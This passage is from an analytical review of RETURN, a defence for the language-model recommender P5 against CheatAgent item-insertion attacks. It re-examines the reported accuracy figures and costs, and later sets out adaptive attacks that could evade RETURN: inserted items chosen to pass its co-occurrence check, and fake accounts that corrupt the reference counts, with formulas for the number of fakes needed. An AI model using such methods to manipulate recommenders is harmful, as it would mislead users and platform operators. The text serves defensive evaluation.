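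This simple filter undoes 45% of the damage on MovieLens-1M, almost as much as RETURN, but only 13% on Taobao. The difference may be due to history length. In the version of Taobao used for P5, users average between seven and eight interactions, compared with about 165 in the full MovieLens-1M data. If the filter removes the wrong three items on Taobao, it can delete nearly half of a user's history. The model also has less data to learn from for each item, with about 11 interactions per product on Taobao compared with 293 per film on MovieLens-1M.

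RETURN does well on Taobao, even though its counts there are just as sparse. The test users' own clean records may help, if the software keeps them in the reference database. One such record supplies a sizeable part of the counts for a product with 11 interactions, so RETURN might do less well on Taobao for people who are not in the database.

**Paraphrasing** uses another language model to rewrite the prompt. This can disrupt an attack made of odd words, but P5 represents items as numbers, and the rewriting model has no information about which products they stand for. Compared with no defence, scores are slightly lower on MovieLens-1M and Taobao, and five more users have a hit on LastFM.

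**Retokenising** breaks the prompt into different tokens. The method tested here, BPE-dropout, randomly skips some of the steps that join characters into longer tokens. A chatbot can usually still process a word split into smaller pieces, while an attack that depends on an exact sequence of tokens may fail. For P5, however, the tokens are the only link between a number and a product. In an example from Xu and colleagues, item 2048 is normally split into "20" and "48". If it is split into "2", "0" and "48" instead, P5 was probably never trained to link that sequence to the product. On Taobao, retokenising leaves about 10 hits among 6,104 users, compared with 527 without any defence.

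Adding a warning to the prompt that the history contains noise, with an instruction to filter it out, has almost no effect. This fits the earlier finding that P5 hardly responds to the meaning of its instructions. Adding five other users' histories to the prompt removes more than a third of the remaining hits on Taobao. Both methods might work better on a recommender built on a general chat model that reads item titles.

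Random deletion is surprisingly effective. It removes three items from a history without checking whether they fit, yet it undoes 22% of the damage on MovieLens-1M and 31% on LastFM. If a history contains 20 genuine items and three inserted ones, only one of the 1,771 possible deletions removes all three insertions, and 64% remove none.

Random deletion must help mainly by disrupting the attack without fully removing it. Ning and colleagues suggest that the insertions are so carefully chosen that disturbing any part of them can weaken their effect. CheatAgent, for instance, places its items between influential neighbours, so deleting one of those neighbours changes the context the item was chosen for. On Taobao, random deletion undoes only 4% of the damage, probably because losing genuine items does more harm when the history is short.

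Ning and colleagues also applied random deletion to each history ten times and combined the results by voting. They conclude that voting generally helps. It improves H@10 in all six combinations of dataset and numbering, but it improves H@5 in only one, leaves it unchanged in three and lowers it in two. Voting may favour items that appear low in many of the lists, which would bring more correct items into the top ten without getting them into the top five.

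### What each part of RETURN contributes

Ning and colleagues built three reduced versions of RETURN to test its parts separately. One uses a random co-occurrence graph, another deletes every suspect item instead of replacing some, and the last purifies the history only once, changing a fixed number of items. The table shows how much of the damage to H@5 each version undoes when items are identified by sequential numbers.

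| Version | MovieLens-1M | LastFM | Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RETURN | 50% | 48% | 47% |
| Random graph | 7% | 10% | 26% |
| Deletion only | 30% | 41% | 46% |
| No voting | 37% | 41% | 26% |

Replacing the co-occurrence graph with a random one removes most of RETURN's benefit on MovieLens-1M and LastFM, so real co-occurrence data matter there. On Taobao, RETURN still undoes 26% of the damage with a random graph. This is puzzling because random deletion with voting does not help on the same data. With a random graph, RETURN also replaces items, and it tends to pick the same items in every run, while random deletion picks new ones each time. Either difference might explain the result, but the experiments do not separate them.

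Replacement helps considerably on MovieLens-1M but makes a difference of only one hit on Taobao (686 against 685). This is unexpected because replacement is meant to keep histories from becoming too short, and Taobao's are by far the shortest of the three. A likely explanation is that Taobao's data are so sparse that most suspect products score zero, so the full version deletes them too.

Voting adds 13 percentage points on MovieLens-1M and 7 on LastFM. It seems to add 21 on Taobao, but the scores without voting may be a copying error, because the same four figures appear elsewhere in the paper as RETURN's scores on clean Taobao histories.

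The comparison with perplexity filtering depends partly on voting, because RETURN combines ten runs while perplexity filtering purifies each history once. Without voting, RETURN undoes 37% of the damage on MovieLens-1M, while perplexity filtering undoes 45%. Perplexity filtering also does better there than the deletion-only version of RETURN, even though that version uses voting. For films with sequential numbers, perplexity may therefore be a better guide to which items to delete than co-occurrence counts. Perplexity filtering with voting might match or beat RETURN on this dataset, but the paper does not include such a version.

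With random numbers, the order clearly reverses, and RETURN undoes 80% of the damage on MovieLens-1M while perplexity filtering undoes 32%. Sequential numbering gives similar numbers to films that people watch together, so an unrelated number may have high perplexity. Random numbering removes this clue but doesn't change RETURN's counts.

Voting also takes time. On LastFM, RETURN takes 0.86 seconds per recommendation, compared with about 0.30 for random deletion, which runs the recommender only once. Perplexity filtering takes 0.73 seconds, random deletion with voting 0.72 and paraphrasing 1.23. Ning and colleagues consider the extra time acceptable, and half a second may not matter to one person. But a large service would have to run the recommender up to ten times per request, or about three times if it skipped duplicate runs.

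### Other attacks and other budgets

RETURN also works against PA, which does more damage than CheatAgent on LastFM. It raises the number of hits from 7 to 27, undoing 54% of the damage. Purification after CheatAgent gives about the same result, 29 hits, even though CheatAgent leaves more hits before purification. Inserting random items does very little damage, leaving 41 hits, which purification raises to 43.

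Ning and colleagues also varied the attack budget Δ on LastFM. The next table gives the H@5 scores as numbers of users with a hit. Without an attack, 44 users have a hit.

| Δ | Attacked | Purified | Damage undone, top five | Damage undone, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 33 | 54% | 43% |
| 2 | 15 | 27 | 41% | 32% |
| 3 | 15 | 29 | 48% | 40% |
| 4 | 13 | 27 | 45% | 36% |
| 5 | 13 | 23 | 32% | 19% |

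RETURN helps at every budget, but it undoes the smallest share of the damage when the attacker inserts five items. It draws the number of items to change, n, from a distribution centred on 3.5, which has much the same effect as a fixed threshold, although Ning and colleagues say that RETURN copes with different budgets because it has no such threshold. If RETURN rounds each draw to the nearest whole number, it changes five or more items in only about 8% of runs. In the rest, at least one of the five inserted items stays in the history, and on LastFM even one can do a lot of harm.

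When the attacker inserts only one item, RETURN instead changes too many. In about 92% of runs it changes at least three items, so at least two of them are the user's genuine choices. The recommender still recovers to 33 hits, the best result in the table, which suggests that on LastFM missing an inserted item harms accuracy more than losing a few genuine ones.

### Choosing how many items to change

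The tests with other distributions of n support the same conclusion. In each, CheatAgent inserts three items into histories from LastFM. The second column of the table is calculated from the mean and variance, again assuming that RETURN rounds to the nearest whole number.

| Mean and variance of n | Chance of changing fewer than three items | H@5 | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0.5 | 2% | 0.0267 | 49% |
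| 3.5 and 0.5 (default) | 8% | 0.0266 | 48% |
| 3.5 and 1.0 | 16% | 0.0229 | 34% |
| 3.5 and 1.5 | 21% | 0.0220 | 31% |
| 3 and 0.5 | 24% | 0.0229 | 34% |

The share of damage undone varies from 31% to 49% across these settings, though Ning and colleagues take the results as evidence that the choice of mean and variance matters little. The two settings that almost always change at least three items give about 29 hits, compared with 24 or 25 for the others. With a variance of 1.5, RETURN gets the same H@5 on LastFM as deleting three items at random. The differences are only a few users, so chance could partly explain the order, but it is what we would expect if RETURN works best when it changes at least as many items as the attacker inserted.

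The default therefore suits attacks that insert three items well, and nearly all the experiments use such attacks. The other defences had a similar advantage, since perplexity filtering and random deletion both removed exactly three items. An operator who raised the mean to handle larger attacks would also change more items in clean histories.

### How much could be chance

The RETURN paper reports one score per test and no measure of variation. Ning and colleagues say they fixed the random seeds, so repeating the experiment with the same seeds should give the same score, but this does not show how much the score would vary with different seeds. Several parts of the experiment are random, including the prefixes with which CheatAgent starts its search, the items that random deletion removes, and RETURN's draws of n.

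The choice of test users also matters, especially on LastFM. *TokenRec* (2024), a paper on another language-model recommender, lists 1,090 users for this dataset. The scores in the main comparison match 44 hits among 1,090 users before the attack, 15 under attack and 29 after purification. If purification had produced three fewer hits, RETURN would have undone 38% of the damage instead of 48%.

The improvement from 15 hits to 29 is still probably real. The evidence is weakest if no user had a hit both before and after purification, because the results would then differ for 44 users. Even then, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 29 to 15 only about one time in 20. The evidence is stronger if some users had hits both times.

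RETURN's lead over random deletion on LastFM is much less certain, because it consists of only five users (29 against 24). In the best case for RETURN, all 24 are also among the 29, and the two defences differ on only those five users. Even then, all five would favour the same defence by chance about one time in 16, so the LastFM results cannot establish that RETURN is better than random deletion.

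The larger datasets provide better evidence. Ning and colleagues describe Taobao as having nearly a million users, but they used a much smaller prepared version, and their scores are consistent with 6,104 test users. RETURN gets 686 hits on this dataset and perplexity filtering gets 571. The difference of 115 users is too large to attribute to the choice of test users, regardless of how many users both defences succeed for. On MovieLens-1M, RETURN gets 836 hits and perplexity filtering gets 787. This difference of 49 users is probably real if the two defences mostly succeed for the same users, but the published scores do not show whether they do.

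LastFM with random numbers is the least reliable test. The clean recommender gets only 14 hits, while RETURN gets 15 and perplexity filtering gets 19. Perplexity filtering therefore beats RETURN here, contrary to Ning and colleagues' statement that RETURN outperforms every other defence on all three datasets. Retokenising, which ruins the recommendations almost everywhere else, matches the clean recommender's 14 hits and so appears to undo all of the damage.

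## What purification costs users who were not attacked

RETURN has no step for deciding whether a history contains inserted items, so it edits every history it receives, deleting or replacing the n items with the lowest scores. With the default settings, the chance that n rounds to zero is about one in 90,000. A user who was not attacked therefore loses genuine items, usually three or four in each run.

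Ning and colleagues measured the effect by running RETURN on the test users' clean histories. The last column gives the number of users with a hit, calculated from H@5 and the same test-group sizes as before.

| Numbering and dataset | H@5 without RETURN | H@5 with RETURN | Change | Users with a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, MovieLens-1M | 0.2116 | 0.1675 | −21% | 1,278 to 1,012 |
| Sequential, LastFM | 0.0404 | 0.0376 | −7% | 44 to 41 |
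| Sequential, Taobao | 0.1420 | 0.1006 | −29% | 867 to 614 |
| Random, MovieLens-1M | 0.1058 | 0.0944 | −11% | 639 to 570 |
| Random, LastFM | 0.0128 | 0.0156 | +22% | 14 to 17 |
| Random, Taobao | 0.1643 | 0.1239 | −25% | 1,003 to 756 |

The top-ten results are similar. With sequential numbers, H@10 falls by 18% on MovieLens-1M, 6% on LastFM and 27% on Taobao. The changes in H@5 on LastFM amount to three users in either direction, so they could easily be due to chance.

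On films, RETURN does more harm to a clean history than inserting random films does. With sequential numbers, inserting three random films reduced hits by only 3% in the CheatAgent experiments, while RETURN reduces them by 21%. RETURN removes some of the genuine films, whereas random insertion leaves them all in place.

### Similar recommendations, fewer hits

For users whose histories contain no inserted items, RETURN reduces hits by between a tenth and nearly a third on two of the three datasets. Ning and colleagues conclude that it "has little impact" on these users, which is a fair description only of the third dataset, LastFM.

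Recommendations made with and without RETURN have a Jaccard similarity (the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.76, and 87% of the items appear in both. These figures measure nearly the same thing, since two sets of equal size that share 87% of their items have a Jaccard similarity of 0.87/1.13 = 0.77. Shannon entropy, a measure of how widely the recommendations are spread over the catalogue, falls from 9.86 to 9.83. If the unit is bits, that is the variety of about 930 equally common items before purification and 910 after.

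Ning and colleagues calculated overlap and entropy from how often each item appears across all users' recommendations. These figures do not show who received which items, so they do not show that recommendations stay personal, although the paper presents them as evidence of this. If purification swapped one listener's jazz list with another's metal list, the overlap would be perfect and the entropy unchanged, but both listeners would have the wrong music. H@5 is the better guide because it compares each list with that user's own next item.

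### How many users an attacker would have to reach

Whether RETURN raises average accuracy depends on how many users are under attack. Let p be that share. As before, C is the score on clean histories, A the score under attack and P the score under attack with RETURN. Let Q be the score on clean histories with RETURN. Switching RETURN on changes the average score by

p(P − A) − (1 − p)(C − Q)

The first term is the gain for attacked users and the second the loss for everyone else. The two are equal when

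p = (C − Q) / [(C − Q) + (P − A)]

On MovieLens-1M with sequential numbers, the defence lowers the score for clean users from 0.2116 to 0.1675, a loss of 0.0441, and raises it for attacked users from 0.0646 to 0.1384, a gain of 0.0738. The losses and gains balance when 0.0441/(0.0441 + 0.0738), or about 37%, of users are under attack. Below that share, the recommender gets more right answers without the defence.

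The same calculation gives these results for the other tests. Random numbering on LastFM is missing because purification did not lower the clean score there.

| Numbering and dataset | Loss per clean user | Gain per attacked user | Break-even, top five | Break-even, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, MovieLens-1M | 0.0441 | 0.0738 | 37% | 38% |
| Sequential, LastFM | 0.0028 | 0.0128 | 18% | 20% |
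| Sequential, Taobao | 0.0414 | 0.0261 | 61% | 61% |
| Random, MovieLens-1M | 0.0114 | 0.0508 | 18% | 16% |
| Random, Taobao | 0.0404 | 0.0305 | 57% | 55% |

The break-even share for LastFM is very uncertain because it is calculated from a loss of only three users and a gain of 14. If the loss had been six users, it would be 30%.

An attack on 37% of the MovieLens-1M users seems unlikely, because CheatAgent needs about 490 queries per history, or roughly 1.1 million in total. If an attacker instead reached 100 out of 10,000 users, RETURN would restore about seven hits among those 100 and remove about 437 among the other 9,900.

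Weaker attacks raise the break-even share because they leave less damage to undo. When the items inserted on LastFM are random, RETURN restores only two hits for attacked users and still loses three for clean users, so it breaks even when about 60% of users are attacked. The counts are tiny, but the increase matters because most clickbait probably resembles random insertion more than it resembles CheatAgent.

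An operator might reasonably care more about attacked users than about the average user. On MovieLens-1M, a CheatAgent attack reduces a user's chance of a hit by about 70%, while purification reduces a clean user's chance by 21%. If the operator values each hit restored to an attacked user as much as five ordinary hits, the break-even share of attacked users falls to about 11%, which is still high.

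### A duplicated row in the Taobao results

The Taobao figures with sequential numbers may contain an error. The paper reports the same four scores for RETURN on clean histories and for RETURN without voting on attacked histories: an H@5 of 0.1006, an H@10 of 0.1250, an NDCG@5 of 0.0765 and an NDCG@10 of 0.0843. Two different experiments on some 6,100 users would hardly ever agree on all four scores, so one row is probably a copy of the other. It is unclear which is right.

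RETURN also does better on attacked Taobao histories than on clean ones, with 686 hits against 614. The difference could be real, although it looks like further evidence of a mistake. RETURN changes about the same number of items in every history. If an attacker has inserted three items and RETURN finds them, most of the changes fall on those items and nearly all the genuine ones survive. In a clean history, every change falls on a genuine item, and the average Taobao user has only six or seven items in the prompt. The same difference appears on Taobao with random numbers, where RETURN gets 804 hits on attacked histories and 756 on clean ones.

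The random-numbering row for clean Taobao histories shows a fall of 25%, and its figures are not repeated elsewhere in the paper. Since the co-occurrence counts do not depend on the numbering, the true fall with sequential numbers may well be similar. If so, the break-even share would be about 57% instead of 61%. The size of the fall on Taobao is therefore uncertain, but it is probably not small.

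### Whether removing accidental clicks makes up for the loss

Even without an attacker, people click on things by mistake. Ning and colleagues argue that the items that RETURN changes usually don't match the user's preferences, so purification might help unattacked users.

The clean-history test already includes any benefit from removing misclicks. A "clean" history is one that CheatAgent did not attack, so it still contains any misclicks the user made. If removing them had helped more than losing genuine items hurt, H@5 would have gone up. It went down in five of the six tests, and the exception is the three extra users on LastFM.

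The test is imperfect because MovieLens-1M consists of ratings, which people enter on purpose, so it probably has few accidental items to remove. The next item, which the recommender has to predict, could also be a misclick, and predicting it correctly should not count in the recommender's favour.

Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2026), in *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias*, avoid the second problem by removing poorly rated items from the test data but not from the training data. They study denoising in conventional recommenders during training, which drops suspicious interactions or gives them less weight. Their accuracy measure, Recall@50, is the share of a user's held-back items that appear in the top 50 recommendations.

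On restaurant reviews from Yelp, the best existing denoising method raised Recall@50 slightly for a matrix-factorisation model, from 0.0857 to 0.0885. LightGCN, the most accurate recommender in the comparison, spreads information along the links between users and items. It scored 0.1215 without denoising and at most 0.1059 with an existing method, even though the test was set up to reward denoising. Zeng and colleagues suggest that LightGCN already smooths out some of the noise by drawing on many linked users. They note that these are single scores without repeated runs.

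### New items and unusual tastes

Purification harms some users more than average. An item that appears in no history in the reference database has no counts, so it scores zero, and RETURN deletes it if it is among the n lowest-scoring items. A customer whose last three purchases are all new releases will typically lose all three, leaving the recommender with an outdated record of her taste. RETURN also cannot choose a new item as a substitute, because the item has no counts with anything else in the history.

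The published experiments hardly test this, because the reference database normally includes the test users' own clean records unless the software leaves them out. Any two items in such a record have a count of at least 1 at the distance that separates them in the clean history. None of these items can score zero, so RETURN can replace them but not delete them. The harm to users who are not in the database could well be greater than the table shows.

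RETURN changes about as many items for people with unusual tastes as for anyone else, but the changes are likely to do more damage. When it replaces one of a mainstream listener's songs, the substitute is probably a song that many similar people play, so little is lost. But if someone listens to both opera and heavy metal, few others in the database share that combination, so the scores depend on a handful of counts. The substitutes will then tend to come from whichever genre is more common in the database.

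Research on denoising during training has found related mistakes:

- *Hard vs. Noise* (2025) reports that genuine interactions which are hard to predict look much like noise, both in the model's predictions and in its loss.
- *Personalized Denoising Implicit Feedback for Robust Recommender System* (2025) finds that some users' normal interactions have a higher loss than other users' noisy ones. A single cut-off for everybody would therefore remove genuine items from some histories and leave noise in others.

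The second paper addresses this by comparing each interaction with the same user's other interactions. RETURN also avoids the single cut-off, by ranking items within one history, but it then changes the lowest-ranked items even if none of them stands out.

Zeng and colleagues explain how denoising can put unpopular items at a disadvantage. Many denoising methods give less weight to interactions with high loss. A model has few examples of an unpopular item, so its loss on that item may be high even when the user likes it. They prove that if losses are higher for unpopular items, these methods shift the training signal towards popular ones. In their experiments, denoising often reduced the number of different items that appeared in at least one user's top 50. The proof does not cover RETURN, which uses counts instead of losses, but RETURN can also treat an item as a poor fit merely because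 it has little data on it.

Their remedy is to denoise unpopular items more gently. If an existing method gives an interaction the weight w, they replace it with

w′ = (1 − s) + s · w

where s is, in their main setting, the square root of the item's popularity relative to the most popular item. Suppose w is 0.4. The most popular item has s = 1 and keeps the weight of 0.4. An item with a hundredth of its interactions has s = 0.1 and gets 0.9 + 0.04 = 0.94, so it counts almost in full. On Yelp this raised the matrix-factorisation model's Recall@50 to 0.0971, the best result for that model. LightGCN reached 0.1140, better than with any other denoising method but still below its 0.1215 without any.

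RETURN could use the same idea by requiring stronger evidence before it changes a rare item. This would protect users who like obscure films, but it would also protect obscure films that an attacker had inserted.

### Purifying only when a detector fires

Most of the harm to users who were not attacked would disappear if RETURN left clean histories alone. Some defences for item text already work this way. *GuardAgent* and P-Scanner, the title scanner by Ning and colleagues, act only on item text they flag as manipulated, but neither checks whether the items in a history belong together.

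The method in *Empowering Denoising Sequential Recommendation with Large Language Model Embeddings* cleans only some histories. It summarises each history as two vectors, one based on the item names and one based on people's behaviour. If the cosine similarity between them is below a threshold, it leaves the history unchanged because the evidence is too inconsistent to act on. This may protect some users with unusual tastes, but it does not detect attacks, and an attacked history could even escape cleaning if the inserted items pushed the similarity below the threshold.

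A real detector would not have to be perfect. Suppose it catches a share t of attacked histories and wrongly flags a share f of clean ones. If the histories it flags are otherwise typical, the break-even share becomes

p = f(C − Q) / [f(C − Q) + t(P − A)]

If a detector catches 90% of attacked histories (t = 0.9) and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones (f = 0.05), purification breaks even when about 3% of MovieLens-1M users are under attack, with sequential numbers, compared with 37% when RETURN edits every history. On Taobao, the figures are about 8% and 61%. The false-alarm rate matters most. A detector that caught every attack but flagged one clean history in five would break even only if about 11% of MovieLens-1M users were under attack.

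RETURN's scores could serve as a simple detector. In the clothing example, the tie scored far below the skirt and heels. An operator could purify a history only if its lowest score fell below a limit, and set that limit so that 5% of clean histories would be purified.

The 5% of users flagged by mistake would most likely be those whose histories include new releases, rare items or unrelated interests, because such histories score low even without an attack. The defence would no longer harm most users, but it could edit the same few people's histories on every visit.

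## Attackers who know the defence, and corrupted reference data

None of the attacks in the RETURN experiments is designed to evade RETURN. CheatAgent is older than the defence and, like PA and random insertion, does not account for the co-occurrence counts that RETURN relies on.

An attacker who knew about RETURN could use those counts too. Security researchers therefore try to break a defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a cat-and-mouse game that usually follows, in which researchers design a defence against existing attacks and attackers then adapt to it. For example, after detectors were built to look for unusual rating patterns in fake accounts, attackers chose ratings without those patterns.

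RETURN's method is public, and Ning and colleagues suggest that operators could build its reference database with public data from platforms such as Amazon, Yelp and Steam. An attacker could download the same data and calculate the same scores without querying the recommender.

### Inserted items that pass the check

The adaptive attacker's problem is CheatAgent's original one with an extra condition:

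δ* = arg max L(X + δ, Y), with at most Δ insertions in δ and A_i ≥ τ for every inserted item i

RETURN gives each item i in a history a score, A_i, and changes the n items with the lowest scores. An inserted item survives if at least n genuine items score lower. The lowest score that lets an insertion survive, τ, therefore depends on the rest of the history.

With the default settings, n is 4 or less in about 92% of runs. The attacker can therefore aim to have at least four genuine items score below every insertion. If this works, RETURN edits only genuine items in those runs and leaves all the insertions in place. The vote over ten runs does not help, since nearly all of them edit the wrong items. The user would probably get worse recommendations than with no defence.

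CheatAgent would need only a small change. It already tries a hundred candidates at each position. The attacker could look up their scores and discard those that fail before querying the recommender. The attacker could also favour rare items, which can get high scores from a single chance match, like the belt in the earlier example.

Another way to pass is to insert items that support one another. Suppose the attacker inserts a suit, a tie and a shirt between the skirt and the heels:

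skirt, suit, tie, shirt, heels

In the earlier table, suits account for 16 of the tie's 20 companions at distance 1 and shirts for 2. These two neighbours alone give the tie a score of 0.9, compared with 0.1 when it was the only insertion. Insertions that fit each other can therefore score well even if they don't fit the customer's taste. The skirt and heels are now four places apart, so they may get little support from each other and become the lowest-scoring items.

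An attacker who keeps the inserted items together could weaken the attack, because much of CheatAgent's effect comes from placing items between influential neighbours. A defence could also look for small groups of items with no links to the rest of the history, but it would risk removing items that reflect a person's secondary interests.

### How much damage a fitting item can do

It is unclear whether items that pass RETURN's check can still do much damage, and the published results provide evidence both ways.

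RETURN undoes 50% of the damage on MovieLens-1M with real co-occurrence counts but only 7% with a random graph. The films that CheatAgent inserts must therefore tend to have low co-occurrence scores, and requiring a minimum score would exclude many of them. But CheatAgent prompts its language model for items the user would not want, and nothing in the attack discourages low-scoring choices. There may be equally harmful films with higher scores that the attack was not designed to find.

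Some of CheatAgent's insertions seem to get past RETURN, even though CheatAgent doesn't try to avoid detection. With sequential numbers on MovieLens-1M, 1,012 users have a hit when RETURN purifies clean histories, and 836 do when it purifies attacked ones. If RETURN had found every insertion, it would have changed fewer genuine films in the attacked histories than in the clean ones, so the attacked histories should have produced at least as many hits. The 176 missing hits probably come from insertions that survived, or that distorted the scores and made RETURN change the wrong films.

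The small effect of random films suggests that poor fit alone does not make an item harmful. The harm depends largely on how the model responds to a particular film at a particular position in the user's history, which RETURN does not measure.

Researchers could settle the question by running CheatAgent with several values of τ and measuring H@5 with and without RETURN. If the damage disappeared as τ rose, RETURN would still help against attackers who knew about it, because it would limit them to weak insertions. If the damage remained, the published recovery rates would apply only to attackers unaware of RETURN. No one seems to have published an adaptive test of RETURN, though one could easily have gone unnoticed.

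A defence can also try to keep up with attackers by learning. During training, *GuardAgent* gets pairs of item texts, one genuine and one manipulated, picks the one it thinks is manipulated, and then receives the right answer. After a batch of mistakes, a language model compares the two texts in each pair, looks for patterns across the batch and revises the written rules that the detector uses. This works only if someone can supply correct answers for the new attack, which would be difficult for inserted items because an odd purchase may be genuine.

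### One source for the model and the defence

Ning and colleagues built the reference database from the recommender's own training set, although they call it "external", so its co-occurrence counts are not independent evidence about which items belong together. Anyone who can plant fake accounts in the training set corrupts the recommender and the defence at the same time.

In the earlier example, the attacker's fake accounts buy an eyebrow pencil straight after a popular lipstick. These purchases teach the recommender to suggest the pencil, but they also raise the count for the pair, so RETURN gives the pencil a higher score when it appears next to the lipstick in a real customer's history. Mao and colleagues create the same kind of link in IndirectAD.

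Corrupted counts could even make RETURN insert the attacker's product. If fake accounts made the pencil the item that appears most often with the lipstick, RETURN might add the pencil to the histories of lipstick buyers who had never clicked on it, including users the attacker had not targeted directly. The experiments do not test this, but it follows from the replacement formula.

An operator could use a separate database, but it would have to cover the same items. That is feasible for films, which are the same on every platform, but harder for a marketplace where sellers post their own listings. Public data would also be easier for the attacker to study. The operator could instead use an old copy of its own data, which would exclude recent fake accounts. But products added since then would have no counts, and RETURN would treat them as suspect.

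### Random noise and missing data

Ning and colleagues used the LastFM dataset to test the effect of poor reference data. They added random items to the histories in the reference database, or deleted items from them, and then rebuilt the co-occurrence graphs. As before, CheatAgent inserted three items into each test user's history. The user counts in the table are calculated from the published scores.

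| Reference data | H@5 | Users with a hit, top five | Users with a hit, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0266 | 29 | 42 |
| 15% random items added | 0.0294 | 32 | 45 |
| 30% random items added | 0.0294 | 32 | 48 |
| 15% of items deleted | 0.0165 | 18 | 35 |
| 30% of items deleted | 0.0165 | 18 | 35 |
| Random graph | 0.0165 | 18 | 35 |
| No purification | 0.0138 | 15 | 26 |

Adding noise did not lower the scores. They rose slightly, but a gain of three to six users could easily be chance. Ning and colleagues explain that a little noise hardly changes the overall pattern of counts, which is reasonable for noise spread at random over the catalogue.

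The deletion results are hard to believe. Deleting 15% of the data gave the same figures as deleting 30% on all four accuracy measures. Both also gave the same hit ratios as a random graph, as if the remaining 85% or 70% of the data were useless. Ning and colleagues conclude that RETURN needs enough data to work, which is surely true, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

By a rough calculation, the deletion and noise tests should disturb the counts for neighbours to a similar extent. If the deletions are random, deleting 15% of the items leaves both members of a neighbouring pair in place about 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85). Adding 30% random items leaves about 77% of neighbouring pairs next to each other (1/1.3). Yet one test left 32 users with a hit and the other only 18. A mistake in the deletion test is a likely explanation.

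Even if all the figures are right, the test uses random noise rather than a deliberate attack. A catalogue of 4,000 items has about eight million possible pairs, so if 10,000 random insertions created 20,000 new neighbouring pairs, a given pair would have about one chance in 400 of gaining a count. An attacker could instead direct every fake co-occurrence at the same pair. The test also corrupts only the reference database, so it does not show what happens when the same fake accounts corrupt the recommender too.

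### The cost of corrupting a count

The formula for RETURN's score shows how many fake co-occurrences an attacker would need. Suppose an item has T companions on record at distance 1, and none of them is a certain neighbour that the attacker has chosen. Adding m fake co-occurrences with that neighbour raises their joint count to m and the item's total to T + m. To give the neighbour a share x of the total, the attacker needs

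m / (T + m) = x, and so m = xT / (1 − x)

The most efficient method is to place the item at the end of each fake history, right after the chosen neighbour. An item in the middle would gain another companion at distance 1, which would increase T without raising the joint count.

The table gives the formula's results for different items, rounded up. The results for the average items assume each interaction provides two companions at distance 1.

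| Item | Existing companions (T) | Fakes for a 10% share | Fakes for a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New item | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average Taobao product | 22 | 3 | 22 |
| Average MovieLens-1M film | 586 | 66 | 586 |
| Very popular film | 6,000 | 667 | 6,000 |

A share of 10% would often be enough. If a genuine film appears in a history with nine others that each contribute 0.01, it scores 0.09. The attacker's film would score at least 0.10 from its chosen neighbour alone.

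If each fake account supplies one co-occurrence, an attacker needs only three accounts for an average Taobao product. That is about 0.05% of the 6,104 users in the prepared dataset, the lowest proportion Mao and colleagues tested in IndirectAD. The false match helps the attacker only in histories that contain the chosen neighbour at the right distance. But the attacker can choose a very popular neighbour without adding accounts, because the formula does not include the neighbour's total.

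Dividing the co-occurrence count by the totals of both items, as *SourceFlow* does, would force an attacker to add more fake co-occurrences to link an item to a popular neighbour. If an item has ten companions and its neighbour has 6,000, the attacker needs two fake co-occurrences to give the pair a score of 0.1 under RETURN's formula, but 70 if the operator divides by the square root of the product of the two totals.

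An attacker needs more fake co-occurrences to make RETURN insert a product as a substitute, because the share then depends on the neighbour's total. Making the pencil 10% of the companions of a lipstick with a total of 6,000 would take 667 fake co-occurrences. Rare neighbours require fewer, but they appear in fewer histories.

### Fake co-visits on real platforms

Attackers can corrupt such counts on live services. Yang and Gong, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), studied systems that count how often people visit two items together, such as two videos in the same browser session. A service can use these counts for lists such as "people who viewed this also viewed". Yang and Gong describe the similarity between items i and j as

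s(i, j) = w(i, j) / f(w_i, w_j)

where w(i, j) is the number of joint visits and w_i and w_j are the total visits to each item. According to a Google publication that they cite, YouTube's version of f multiplied the two totals. Amazon's used the square root of the product.

To promote a video, the attacker picks an "anchor" video and runs a script that visits the two together. The promoted video has to become more similar to the anchor than the last video on the anchor's list. With YouTube's version of the formula, the anchor's total cancels out of this comparison. If the promoted video has w visits and none of them were joint visits with the anchor, the number of fake joint visits required is

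m > xw / (1 − x)

where x is the share of visits to the last video on the list that were joint visits with the anchor. This is the same expression as for RETURN, and it favours unpopular items for the same reason. If x is 2%, a video with 500 visits needs 11 fake joint visits, while one with 50,000 needs 1,021.

YouTube also excluded videos with fewer than a minimum number of visits. If the minimum were 1,000, the video with 500 visits would need at least 500 more to be included. A minimum would protect RETURN less well, because the operator could not keep the rare items that people chose without also keeping those that an attacker inserted.

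Yang and Gong promoted 20 YouTube videos within three weeks using one moderately powerful computer. On average, each video appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 anchor videos, which together had more than 600,000 views. They also report successful attacks on eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. Attackers don't need inside information. In simulations, those who could see only the public recommendation lists and review numbers had almost a third of the effect of those who knew all the counts.

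These experiments are about a decade old, and the services may have better protection now. YouTube also counted anonymous visits, while an attack on RETURN's database would probably require accounts with histories. Still, the results give reason to doubt that co-occurrence data from an open platform are clean. Yang and Gong suggest showing each video's view count only as a range. In their simulations, this reduced the damage by making attacks harder to plan.

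### What a guarantee would require

Testing a defence against more attacks cannot rule out a stronger attack. A guarantee would have to cover every possible attack within a given budget. *PORE* provides such a guarantee for fake accounts in the training data of conventional recommenders. If there are at most e fake accounts, at least r of a user's top N recommendations stay the same, whatever ratings those accounts contain.

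*PORE* trains many recommenders, each on a small random sample of users, and combines their recommendations by vote. The attack cannot affect a recommender whose sample contains no fake accounts. On MovieLens-1M, the default sample has 500 of the 6,040 users, so with ten fake accounts about 42% of samples contain none. Jia and colleagues use the votes to calculate how much the other recommenders could change the result in the worst case.

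The method loses little accuracy when there is no attack. With samples of 1,000 users on MovieLens-1M, the share of the top ten recommendations that matched a user's held-back films fell from 27.0% to 26.3% for one type of recommender and rose from 32.4% to 36.3% for another. But the default settings require 100,000 recommenders, which is possible with simple conventional models but hardly with language models. The guarantee also weakens as the number of fake accounts grows, and it does not cover promotion attacks, which Jia and colleagues leave to future work.

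An operator could apply the same idea to a single history without retraining. The operator would pick a few items from the history at random, ask the model for one recommendation, repeat this with other random selections, and count each recommendation as a vote. Selections without inserted items would produce the same votes as before the attack.

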